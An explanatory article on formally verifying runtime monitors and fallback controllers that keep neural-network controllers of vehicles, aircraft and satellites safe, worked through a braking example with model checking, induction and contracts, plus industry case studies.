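# Verifying runtime monitors for learned controllers with model checking and theorem proving

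## Learned controllers, monitors and fallback controllers

A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses what the system does next. Engineers traditionally write controllers as explicit rules or equations. Many now train a neural network instead, because a network can learn tasks that are hard to capture in rules, such as driving in traffic. Such a network is called a learned controller, and the physical system it controls is called the plant.

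A learned controller's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and an engineer can't read them to predict much about what the network will do in an untested situation. Engineers therefore often leave the network unverified and add a monitor, a small program that checks the state of the plant or the action the network proposes, and can refuse the action. After a refusal, a fallback controller takes over. It is simple enough to trust, and in a car it might only brake. (It is also called a baseline, backup or reversionary controller, and the whole approach is often called run time assurance.) If the monitor and the fallback controller are correct, the plant stays safe even when the network is badly wrong. Engineers check that they are correct with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its requirement.

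### Why the network itself is hard to prove safe

Testing alone is not enough. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable at a probability of one in a billion. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) relate this figure to flight hours in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. One aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 100,000 years to log a billion flight hours.

Proof is also difficult because the network runs in a loop with the plant, so each action affects the state the network reacts to next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) establishes how hard the problem is in the worst case for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. The paper considers networks with only four units per layer, whose output is repeatedly fed back as input, as in a control loop. The problem is to decide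 whether such a system, started somewhere in a given box, can ever reach another given box. For a modest number of steps, this is NP-complete, so every known method needs exponential time on some instances. If the number of steps may be exponentially large, it is NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method. With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Katz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and the newer result shows that keeping the network narrow does not remove the difficulty.

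The hard instances in that proof are networks built to imitate a computer. A network trained to keep its distance from the car ahead may be far easier to verify, and practical results are better evidence of whether it is. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification tools on twelve benchmark problems. In one of them, a cruise-control network of five layers with 20 units each must keep a safe gap for five seconds while the lead car brakes. The paper's new tool, CLIPPER, certified this in half a second, and four of the other five tools needed between 10 and 111 seconds. No tool settled the problems involving a quadrotor, a drone whose state takes twelve numbers to describe, or a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. Progress is quick (CLIPPER beat earlier tools of its own family by factors of 3.5 to 1,000), but the networks are small and the cruise-control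 result covers only five seconds of driving.

The time limit exists because the tools' overestimates accumulate. At each step, the tools compute an outer boundary around all the states the plant could reach. Each boundary is slightly too large and the next inherits the excess, so after enough steps the boundary is too loose to prove anything. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason such tools cannot offer guarantees for unlimited time. The large general-purpose models that some robots now carry present a further obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points to severe problems of specification as well as scale, because somebody has to define what "correct" means for an open-ended component before anyone can prove that it is correct.

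### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard arrangement of a complex controller (here, the learned controller), a monitor and a fallback controller around one plant. It relies on a recoverable region, which *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines as the set of states from which the fallback controller can meet the safety requirement. Inside this region, the learned controller may take any action. When the plant is about to leave the region, the monitor hands control to the fallback controller. The switching rule is the condition under which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

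Being recoverable is a stricter condition than being unharmed. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that waited until the car was that close would intervene too late to prevent the crash.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the monitor and fallback controller keep the plant out of unsafe states. Let f(s, a) be the state one control step after action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the fallback controller would take in s. The recoverable region R must contain no unsafe state, and f(s, β(s)) must lie in R whenever s does. The monitor must reject every action a for which f(s, a) falls outside R. Suppose the plant starts in R. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the next state is in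 R. If it rejects the action, the fallback controller acts, and the next state is also in R. The plant therefore stays in R at every step and never reaches an unsafe state.

Nothing in this argument mentions the network. Engineers can retrain it, enlarge it or replace it, and the proof still stands.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody can verify and a slower, verified bubble sort. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, drop or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list always ends up correctly sorted, usually quickly. In control, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, so the Simplex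 monitor lets a doubtful command through as long as the simple controller could still handle the resulting state.

The proof burden has shifted to the fallback controller and the switching rule, and it is still substantial. The proof must show that the fallback controller works from every state in the region and that the switching rule never lets the plant leave it. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software must run on time. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback controller and a correct switching rule, but the guarantee is lost if these are not verified. An overcautious proof can make the region too small, which causes the monitor to interrupt the network even when its actions are safe.

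### From software upgrades to neural networks

Simplex was originally meant for factories and defence systems whose operators dared not improve their control software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a line manager who blocked a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped the whole process. The usual protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. Voting does not protect against a design error that all the copies share, and it creates what they call the upgrade paradox. An improvement installed on a minority of the computers is outvoted, but if engineers upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

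Simplex let a new controller run while a trusted one stood ready to take over. To demonstrate this, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless it is constantly corrected, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747.

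The argument against voting applies equally to neural networks, because copies of a network share its faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites such shared faults as a reason to pair dissimilar components. Phan and colleagues put a neural controller into the architecture in 2019 and tried it on a rover and an artificial pancreas. In the traditional design, the fallback controller kept control once it took over. Their design retrains the network while the fallback controller is in control, then returns control to the network. In one training experiment, on an inverted pendulum, they replaced each bad action with the fallback controller's action and trained on the replacement. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks that were instead penalized for such proposals made none. It seems that a network protected by a monitor during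 training may never learn to act safely without it.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the requirement to prove the fallback controller safe in advance with checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. Zheng and colleagues now propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that contain large language and vision models.

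### Monitors that warn and monitors that intervene

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that a cockpit voice warning gave the altitude and then the command to pull up, and the instructor shouted the same command over the radio three times, but the pilot could not hear them. A newer system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

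The voice and Auto GCAS were both monitors. Researchers call the voice's task runtime verification, where the monitor observes and reports, and Auto GCAS's task runtime enforcement, where the monitor must prevent the violation. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) stresses that enforcement is harder because the monitor has to predict how the plant will behave. Monitors in a Simplex architecture always do enforcement.

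Because a monitor intervenes, its false alarms also do harm. A monitor that never let the network act would be trivially safe, but nobody would use it. The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". One pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### What the two kinds of tool do

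A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that a vehicle never passes a given point. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and a recording of the run up to that moment proves it. "The vehicle eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a vehicle that has not arrived may still be on its way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites a classical result by Schneider from 2000 that monitors which watch a run and cut it short can enforce only safety properties.

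A model is a mathematical description of a system that specifies its possible states and which states can follow each one. Proofs are about models, so they apply to the real system only as far as the model matches it. A model of a Simplex architecture can allow the network to propose any available action at each decision, so a proof that covers all these choices also covers whatever the real network proposes.

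A model checker is a program that automatically explores all behaviours of a model to check whether a property holds. The user supplies the model and the property. The checker reports either that the property holds or a counterexample, a sequence of states permitted by the model that ends in a violation. It may also run out of memory or time, because each additional variable multiplies the number of states.

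In a theorem prover, people or automatic procedures build a proof and the program checks every step. The user has to do more work than with a model checker, usually supplying the central idea of the proof as well as the model and the claim. But one proof can cover infinitely many states, such as every real-valued position and speed, and can leave the braking force as a symbol instead of a number. When an attempt stalls, the user sees what remains unproved, but often can't tell from it whether the claim is false or the proof is missing the right idea. The counterexample a model checker produces is much easier to learn from, which is a good reason to try a model checker first.

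### A vehicle that must not pass 100 metres

Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose fallback controller applies maximum braking. A simplified version of that rover is enough to demonstrate both tools.

A vehicle starts at rest at 0 m on a straight track and must never pass 100 m. Every second, a learned controller chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 4 m/s² for that full second. Braking can stop the vehicle but not reverse it. The fallback controller always brakes, so the monitor only has to accept or reject proposals to accelerate. Each acceptance or rejection applies for one second only. With position x in metres and speed v in metres per second, the state changes over one second as follows.

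| Action | Speed afterwards | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | v + 2 | x + v + 1 |
| Brake, with v at least 4 | v − 4 | x + v − 2 |
| Brake, with v below 4 | 0 | x + v²/8 |

The last entry is the stopping distance, and it holds for any speed if the vehicle brakes long enough. Braking from speed v takes v/4 seconds at an average speed of v/2, which makes v²/8 metres. Position plus stopping distance is therefore the point where the vehicle would come to rest if it braked from now on. This suggests a first switching rule, under which the monitor accepts acceleration whenever

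x + v²/8 ≤ 100.

After five seconds of continuous acceleration, for example, the vehicle is at 25 m and moving at 10 m/s. It could stop at 37.5 m, so the monitor lets it accelerate for another second. When the sum exceeds 100, the monitor rejects further acceleration and the vehicle brakes. The rule needs only the vehicle's position and speed. Model checkers and theorem provers can check whether this rule keeps the vehicle from passing 100 m, whatever the network proposes.

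## Stating the claim to be proved

"The monitor keeps the vehicle safe" is too vague for a tool to check. It leaves open where the vehicle may start, how often the monitor acts and how well the brakes work. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, make such a claim precise for a train that must stop before a given point. They write it as

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

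In words, if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe holds after any number of rounds, each consisting of a control decision (Ctrl) and a period of motion (Plant). The asterisk means repetition, and the square brackets mean that the claim covers every possible run. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations. Model checkers use other notations but require the same information.

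### The claim for the braking example

For the vehicle that must not pass 100 m, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initial states | x = 0 and v = 0 |
| Control decision | The learned controller proposes to accelerate or brake. The vehicle accelerates only if the controller proposes it and x + v²/8 ≤ 100. Otherwise it brakes. |
| Plant | The position and speed change as the laws of motion for the chosen action dictate |
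| Cycle time | 1 second |
| Safety property | x ≤ 100 |
| Assumptions | The monitor reads x and v exactly, decisions take effect at once, and the vehicle always accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² |

The claim is that a vehicle starting at rest at 0 m is never beyond 100 m at the end of a one-second round, whatever the learned controller proposes. This is either true or false, and a tool can try to determine which.

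A vehicle at 90 m moving at 20 m/s needs another 50 m to stop, so a claim that allowed this as an initial state would be false for every monitor. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, exclude such states from their claim about a car following another on a highway. A claim can also cover too few initial states. The claim stated above does not cover a vehicle that is already rolling when someone switches the monitor on.

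The cycle time determines how far the vehicle can travel before the monitor can act again. A vehicle accelerating from 20 m/s covers 21 m in one second and 44 m in two. Computers don't run at perfectly regular intervals, so Feng and colleagues let each period of motion last any time up to a maximum T. Their claim therefore also covers the moments between decisions, when a system might break a rule and recover before the next check. The braking example doesn't need to cover those moments, because the vehicle never reverses and so is always furthest along at the end of the second.

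The assumptions are the easiest part to get wrong, because the tool does not check them. Prebet and colleagues proved their highway claim for a car that slows down when its controller commands braking. They then found that in the simulator used to train the original networks, the brake command only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The proof was correct but did not apply to that car, so they had to train a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

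### Replacing the network with a free choice

Engineers usually represent the learned controller in the claim without modeling the network or its weights. Instead, they allow the control decision to be any command that the actuators accept, every time a decision is made. The braking example has two such commands. In a second train model, by Feng and colleagues, the controller may request any acceleration between the hardest braking and the strongest acceleration. Engineers assign no probabilities to the allowed commands, which include some that no sensible network would pick.

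Over ten seconds, the controller in the braking example can make 1,024 different sequences of proposals. A given network produces one of them and may produce another after retraining. If the vehicle stays short of 100 m under all 1,024, it does so before and after retraining, and even if the network contains a bug or an attacker has altered it. The same reasoning works for runs of any length.

Prebet and colleagues applied this argument to a real network design. Their network outputs three scores, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Their safety proof covered a more general controller, which can pick any acceleration that passes a check. To connect the two, they let the three scores take any values and proved by machine that every resulting movement of the car was already possible under the general controller. The safety proof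 therefore also applied to the score-based controller with its checks, whatever the network's weights. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA allowed the same freedom in a general model of the Simplex architecture. Its users can describe a component in detail or leave it open, and every system they derive from the model inherits the safety proof.

Modeling the network as a free choice of commands covers any valid command it might issue, but assumes that one arrives in every cycle. The claim therefore does not cover a network that responds three seconds late or outputs something that is not a number, unless the monitor treats a missing or invalid command as one it has refused. The claim also fails if the network can overwrite the monitor's memory.

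Because the network's choice is free, the monitor must be cautious enough to handle the worst proposal at every moment. This caution does no harm when the network is poor. Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard. Their first network crashed in 99.6% of them without a monitor and in none with one, and the monitor tripled its average score for driving performance. With a good network, some of the monitor's interventions will be unnecessary.

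### Assuming bounds on the network's output

Engineers can avoid some of this caution by making an assumption about the network. Suppose that the network in the braking example never outputs a command to accelerate once the vehicle is past 50 m. The vehicle starts from rest and gains at most 2 m/s every second, so it reaches 50 m at no more than about 14 m/s. Even if it began one last second of acceleration at that point, it could stop before 98 m, so under this assumption it needs no monitor.

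But someone must then show that the network proposes braking at every position beyond 50 m and every speed, and show it again after each retraining. This can fail, as Prebet and colleagues found when they checked whether their networks always chose actions that the monitor would accept. The tool returned 14,917 regions of inputs where the first network did not. They trained a second network on traffic with more emergency braking, and it drove 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the tool still found 11,059 such regions. The assumption was false for both networks, and the test runs had not revealed this for the second.

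A monitor can enforce the assumption instead. If it rejects every proposal to accelerate beyond 50 m, the argument above holds without any assumption about the network. Such a monitor is crude, though, because a vehicle that had stopped at 60 m could never move again.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. Here the free choice applies to the estimates, so they may be arbitrarily wrong, and no steering controller can then keep the aircraft within those limits. With perfect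 estimates, the model checker found no violation.

Between these extremes, the researchers computed the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. This condition is much looser than requiring every estimate to be correct. In their coarsest model, the network can give nine different estimates. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to one side and pointing more than about 12 degrees off, the correct estimate is safe, and so are two incorrect ones, because they do not lead to a dangerous steering command.

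They consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the proof would have to model the camera, the changing light and a 24-layer network. So they turned the assumption into a monitor and used a probabilistic model of the camera errors to estimate how often it would intervene. The monitor receives only TaxiNet's estimates, not the true position, so it has to reject some harmless sequences of estimates. For other systems, there may be no condition on the estimates alone that guarantees safety.

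### Contracts between components

The premise about TaxiNet is a requirement on one part of the aircraft that another part depends on. Engineers write such requirements as contracts. A component's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs or surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a version in which, at every step, the component may rely on the assumption and must satisfy the guarantee.

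Contracts let engineers prove a system safe piece by piece. If the steering keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the estimates meet condition A, and the camera network's estimates always do, then the two together keep the aircraft on the taxiway. AGREE, a tool that Collins Aerospace (2025) uses, checks that each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components that feed it. It also checks that the guarantees of a component's parts together imply the component's own guarantee.

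In the braking example, the monitor's contract assumes an exact position reading. If the sensor's contract guarantees the position only to within 2 m, engineers can see the mismatch before anyone builds the vehicle. They can then buy a better sensor or have the monitor use a limit of 98 m. The free choice of commands can also be written as a contract, which requires only that the network output "accelerate" or "brake".

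In *ScenicProver* (2025), a run satisfies a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee in that run, so a run in which the assumption is false satisfies the contract no matter what the component does. For example, a monitor that assumes exact readings and gets wrong ones can let the vehicle through the barrier without breaking its contract. Someone therefore has to be responsible for each assumption, including those about the outside world, such as the grip of the road, which no component guarantees.

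### The Collins taxiing aircraft

According to the project's page on Assured Autonomy, Collins Aerospace built a more elaborate arrangement on a Boeing test platform with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the monitors that check whether the aircraft is straying from the centreline.

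Three of the monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. The second finds the painted line in camera images with traditional edge detection, and is used when GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, and is used when neither of the others is available. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data, which helps determine when the system can return to normal after an intervention.

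The selected estimate goes to a component called the contingency manager, which commands the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. The command depends on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs of correctness, and used AGREE to verify the contracts of the whole architecture. The contingency manager can guarantee a timely halt only if the estimate it receives is accurate to a known margin and the aircraft brakes as its data predict, so the contracts have to cover both conditions. The inertial estimate starts from the best GPS or camera estimate, so it inherits any error in that estimate.

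To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly, for example on morning images only, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that Collins later put a similar arrangement around a collision-avoidance network, with a backup planner. Both designs follow the aviation standard ASTM F3269-17, and the hope is that this approach could let operators change the network without recertifying the whole vehicle. Cofer's slides also raise the question of whether the monitors and the backup will be easier to verify than the network. For the taxiing aircraft, one network needed four monitors, a selector and a contingency manager.

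### From written requirements to checkable ones

In industry, a claim usually starts as a list of requirements in English. In *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions* (2020), Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues measured the effort needed to make such a list precise. GE Aviation was building a monitor to keep a drone inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. The untrusted component was an open-source autopilot rather than a neural network, but this makes no difference because the monitor doesn't rely on either being correct.

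One requirement was that the monitor declare a violation only after three consecutive bad position readings, presumably so that a single faulty reading would not end a flight. If the braking monitor waited for three bad readings, a vehicle at 20 m/s could accelerate for two more seconds and travel another 44 m. The claim "the drone never crosses the fence" is false for such a monitor, so a provable claim must allow a margin beyond the fence. The English text also lists several kinds of violation without specifying whether the same kind must occur three times in a row.

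The study compared DOORS, a widely used requirements database, with ASSERT, GE's own tool for formal requirements. An engineer with long experience of DOORS and little knowledge of formal methods put seven requirements through both processes. In one requirement about GPS readings, ASSERT flagged an undefined term and a quantity applied to the wrong type of variable, neither of which DOORS checks for.

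| Stage | Traditional | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing test cases | 5 hours | 18 hours |
| Including 30 test cases | 25 hours | 19 hours |
| Projection for 50 requirements | 179 hours | 87 hours |

The whole saving came from the test cases, which took 20 hours by hand and less than a minute with ASSERT. The ASSERT time is for a user who knows the tool, and the engineer did not do this step. One person and seven requirements are also weak evidence for a 24% saving. The projection is weaker still, because it scales up the measured time for the traditional process in proportion but applies an assumed learning curve to the formal one. Scaling the formal process in proportion too would give about 136 hours, so more than half of the projected saving depends on that learning curve.

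A later step produced the more convincing result. GE had modelled the geofence monitor in Simulink, a graphical design tool, and the team wrote contracts for six blocks of the model. NASA's tool CoCoSim proved four of the contracts and produced counterexamples for the other two. The team had not properly limited the size of a geofence or dealt adequately with the precision of the calculations at its edge. After simple corrections, CoCoSim proved all six. These proofs show that the monitor's calculations meet its requirements. A proof that the drone stays within a given distance of the fence would also need a model of the drone's flight, including what it does after the monitor declares a violation.

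The team also planned to skip the hand-built model. Another NASA tool, FRET, translates restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Software from Virginia Tech would then generate the monitor's circuit design from the formulas, and a commercial model checker would verify the circuit against them. Even for a simple geofence rule, FRET's formula was long, which shows why engineers rarely write such formulas by hand. When the study appeared, the team had not yet generated the circuit for its more complex geofence.

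## Searching every state of the switching logic

The claim about the braking vehicle covers runs of any length, so nobody could check it one run at a time. But different runs often pass through the same states. A vehicle at rest at 6 m has the same possible futures however it got there, so a model checker needs to examine that state only once.

### Explicit search

Explicit search examines the states of a model one by one. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes TLC, a model checker that works this way. TLC records every state it has found and keeps a queue of those whose successors it has not yet computed.

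1. Check the initial states against the safety property, and put them in the record and the queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and compute every state that could follow it.
3. Discard successors that are already in the record. If any of the others violates the property, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Add the remaining successors to the record and to the end of the queue, then return to step 2. If the queue is empty, the search is complete.

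In the braking example, the queue starts with one state, the vehicle at rest at 0 m. If the vehicle brakes, it stays there, and the record already contains that state. If it accelerates, it reaches 1 m at 2 m/s, which is a new state. From there it can reach 4 m at 4 m/s by accelerating, or stop at 1.5 m by braking. The learned controller appears in the model only as this choice between two successors. Where the monitor would reject acceleration, the only successor is the one reached by braking.

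New states join the end of the queue, so the search covers everything that can happen within one second, then within two, and so on. No violation can occur earlier than the first one it finds. TLC stores a pointer from each state to its predecessor and uses these pointers to reconstruct the whole run leading to the violation. In the braking example, the search finds a state in which the vehicle is beyond 100 m after 11 seconds, so the first switching rule is wrong.

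The vehicle's speed is always an even number of metres per second up to 18, and its position is a multiple of half a metre up to 124.5 m. That makes 10 × 250 = 2,500 combinations, but the vehicle can reach only 543 of them. For example, it can never be moving at 18 m/s when it is at 5 m. Engineers can also let a search continue after the first violation and collect all the bad states, as *Constraint-Driven Modeling Enabling Dual Model Checking and Simulation for Discrete Event Systems* (2026) describes. Here, the full search would find that 77 of the 543 states lie beyond 100 m.

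If the queue empties without a violation, the property holds for runs of any length, because every reachable state has been checked. The result applies only to the model, which engineers often have to shrink before searching it. *UFO3* (2025) reports a completed TLC search for a system that dispatches tasks to devices. TLC generated 93,633 states, of which 7,168 were distinct, and found no violation. The model had three tasks and three devices, so the result does not cover systems with more of either.

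The search itself also has a small gap. To save space, TLC records a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC discards the second and may miss a violation that follows from it. For the *UFO3* search, the estimated probability of such a collision was 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is small enough to ignore.

A timeout leaves a much bigger gap. If the search of the braking example timed out after covering ten seconds of driving, it would show only that nothing goes wrong in those ten seconds, and would miss the violation that occurs one second later.

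### How the number of states grows

If several such vehicles drive on separate tracks, each with its own monitor, any state of one vehicle can occur together with any state of another. The total number of states is therefore the product of the number of states for each vehicle.

| Vehicles | Combinations of position and speed | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 543 |
| 2 | 6.25 million | about 295,000 |
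| 3 | 15.6 billion | about 160 million |

Explicit search visits only the reachable states, which makes it much easier here. Storing the fingerprints would take 1.3 gigabytes for three vehicles and about 700 gigabytes for four. In 1999, Yu and colleagues needed 7.5 hours to check a model with 12 million states, and their largest search covered just over 60 million. Computers are far faster now, but a machine 500 times as fast can handle only about one more vehicle.

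Extra detail increases the number of combinations, as extra vehicles do. Recording positions to the centimetre instead of the half metre would multiply that number by 50. A monitor that remembers earlier sensor readings, or a queue of messages between components, also increases it.

### Searching sets of states

Symbolic search describes a set of states with one formula instead of listing its members. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a system with two true-or-false variables, which can be in any state except the one where both are false. A symbolic model checker stores this set of states as "the first or the second is true".

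The search begins with a formula for the initial states. At each step, the checker computes a formula for all the states the system can reach next and tests whether any violates the property. It stops when a step adds no new states, and the property then holds for runs of any length, just as when an explicit search empties its queue. According to Biere and colleagues, early explicit checkers could handle a few million states, while symbolic ones could handle 10²⁰ and more.

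This method suits the three separate vehicles well. Their 160 million reachable states are all the combinations of each vehicle's 543 states, so the checker can store three copies of one description. If the vehicles shared a track and had to keep their distance, the description would not split so neatly into one part per vehicle. Symbolic checkers usually store formulas as graphs called binary decision diagrams, which in bad cases grow exponentially and exhaust the computer's memory.

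### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking, which Biere and his co-authors introduced in 1999, avoids building these diagrams. The checker picks a number of steps k and writes a single formula that describes every run of that length ending in trouble:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula requires that s₀ is an initial state, that each state can follow the one before, and that at least one state violates the property. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, the run they describe is a counterexample.

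For the braking example with k = 10, the formula contains eleven copies of the position and speed and ten free choices by the learned controller. This formula has no solution, but the formula for k = 11 does.

If the solver finds no solution, no violation occurs within k steps. If it times out, the result for the last k it completed still stands. Every finite system has some k that covers all reachable states, and if the formula for that k has no solution, the property holds for runs of any length. In the braking example, 542 steps are enough, because a run that never repeats a state can visit at most 543 states. But finding the smallest sufficient k is often hard. Biere and colleagues also found that the method typically outperformed symbolic search only up to about 60 to 80 steps. A monitor that acts 100 times a second takes 80 steps in 0.8 seconds, so for such a monitor the method is much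 better at finding errors than at ruling them out.

To cover long runs with fewer steps, *Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations* (2025) adds learned relations to the unrolled formula, so one step in the formula can stand for many steps of the system.

### Why induction can fail on a true property

If position and speed can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many states, so the solver uses induction instead of checking them one by one. It checks that the property holds in the initial states, then looks for a single step from a state that satisfies the property to one that violates it. If there is no such step, the property holds in every reachable state.

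For the braking vehicle, "x is at most 100" fails this test even if the vehicle only ever brakes. A vehicle at x = 99 and v = 20 satisfies the property, but after one second of braking it is at 117 m. The vehicle in the example never reaches that state, because its speed never exceeds 18 m/s. But the induction step considers every state that satisfies the property, including states that no run can reach. When the step fails, the property may still be true but too weak to prove by induction on its own.

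The remedy is to prove something stronger. Suppose the condition also requires x + v²/8 ≤ 100, so that the vehicle could still stop in time. This excludes the troublesome state, where the sum is 149. Braking for one second from a speed of at least 4 m/s gives a new sum of

(x + v − 2) + (v − 4)²/8 = x + v²/8,

which is the same as before. Braking from a lower speed also leaves the sum unchanged, so braking can never break the condition. And since v²/8 is never negative, the condition implies that x is at most 100. For a vehicle that starts within the condition and only brakes, this short calculation proves safety at every real-valued position and speed.

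An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Being in the recoverable region of a Simplex architecture is such a condition, so the general argument for that architecture is already a proof by induction.

For acceleration, however, the induction step fails because the first switching rule is wrong. The rule allows acceleration even when the sum is just below 100, and accelerating raises the sum by 1.5v + 1.5. No stronger condition could make the proof work. The solver reports the same kind of failure in both cases, so it helps to search for a counterexample first.

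### k-induction and the search for invariants

k-induction gives the solver more history. The base case is a bounded search, which checks that the first k states of every run satisfy the property. In the induction step, the solver looks for k consecutive states that satisfy the property followed by one that doesn't.

Suppose a vehicle only brakes, with even speeds as before, and the property is just that its position is between 0 and 100 m. Starting at 16 m and 26 m/s, it passes through seven states within the limits and then comes to rest at 100.5 m, so the proof fails with k = 7. It succeeds with k = 8, because a vehicle that is still moving after seven seconds of braking has travelled at least 112 m and cannot have stayed between 0 and 100 m throughout. The condition on the stopping distance is no longer necessary, since requiring eight consecutive positions within the limits rules out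 the dangerous speeds, but the formula is much longer.

For some true properties, k-induction fails at every k, for example when an unreachable state can repeat any number of times before leading to a violation. Biere and colleagues describe a refinement that considers only runs without repeated states. For a finite system, some k must then succeed, although it may be impractically large. A system with real-valued variables can run for ever without repeating a state, so the refinement does not guarantee that any k will succeed.

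Other tools look for the missing condition automatically. One family, property-directed reachability, starts from a state that broke the induction step, such as 99 m at 20 m/s, and checks whether any run can reach it. If not, the tool adds a condition that excludes this state and as many similar ones as possible. It repeats this until every step preserves the collected conditions. The user then has a proof for unlimited time and an invariant that a separate program can check. If the tool times out first, the conditions collected so far may be useful clues, but they do not prove the property.

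### The CubeSat study

Gross (2016) tried these methods on a Simplex architecture at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, in *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System*. The architecture controlled a CubeSat, a small satellite that turns by changing the speed of four internal wheels. The fallback was a conventional controller that limits its own commands. Gross modeled the learned controller as a free choice of commands.

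The thesis sets thirteen requirements. Formal proof covered two of them, and Gross tested the others by simulating the fallback controller.

| Requirements | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Maximum acceleration and speed of the wheels | Proved for all four wheels |
| 3 | Pointing to within 1 degree | Met in all 257 simulations |
| 4–6 | Turning to any angle about each axis | Met in all 1,080 simulations |
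| 7 | Turning at more than 3 degrees per second | Missed in 2 of 257 simulations |
| 8–12 | Drift, settling time and rise time | Met in all 257 simulations |
| 13 | Overshooting the target by at most 50% | Missed in all 257 simulations |

The two misses on turning speed occurred in small turns, for which a high speed would have been undesirable. The overshoot result came largely from a poor definition of overshoot, but even under two better definitions, at least 63 simulations missed the target.

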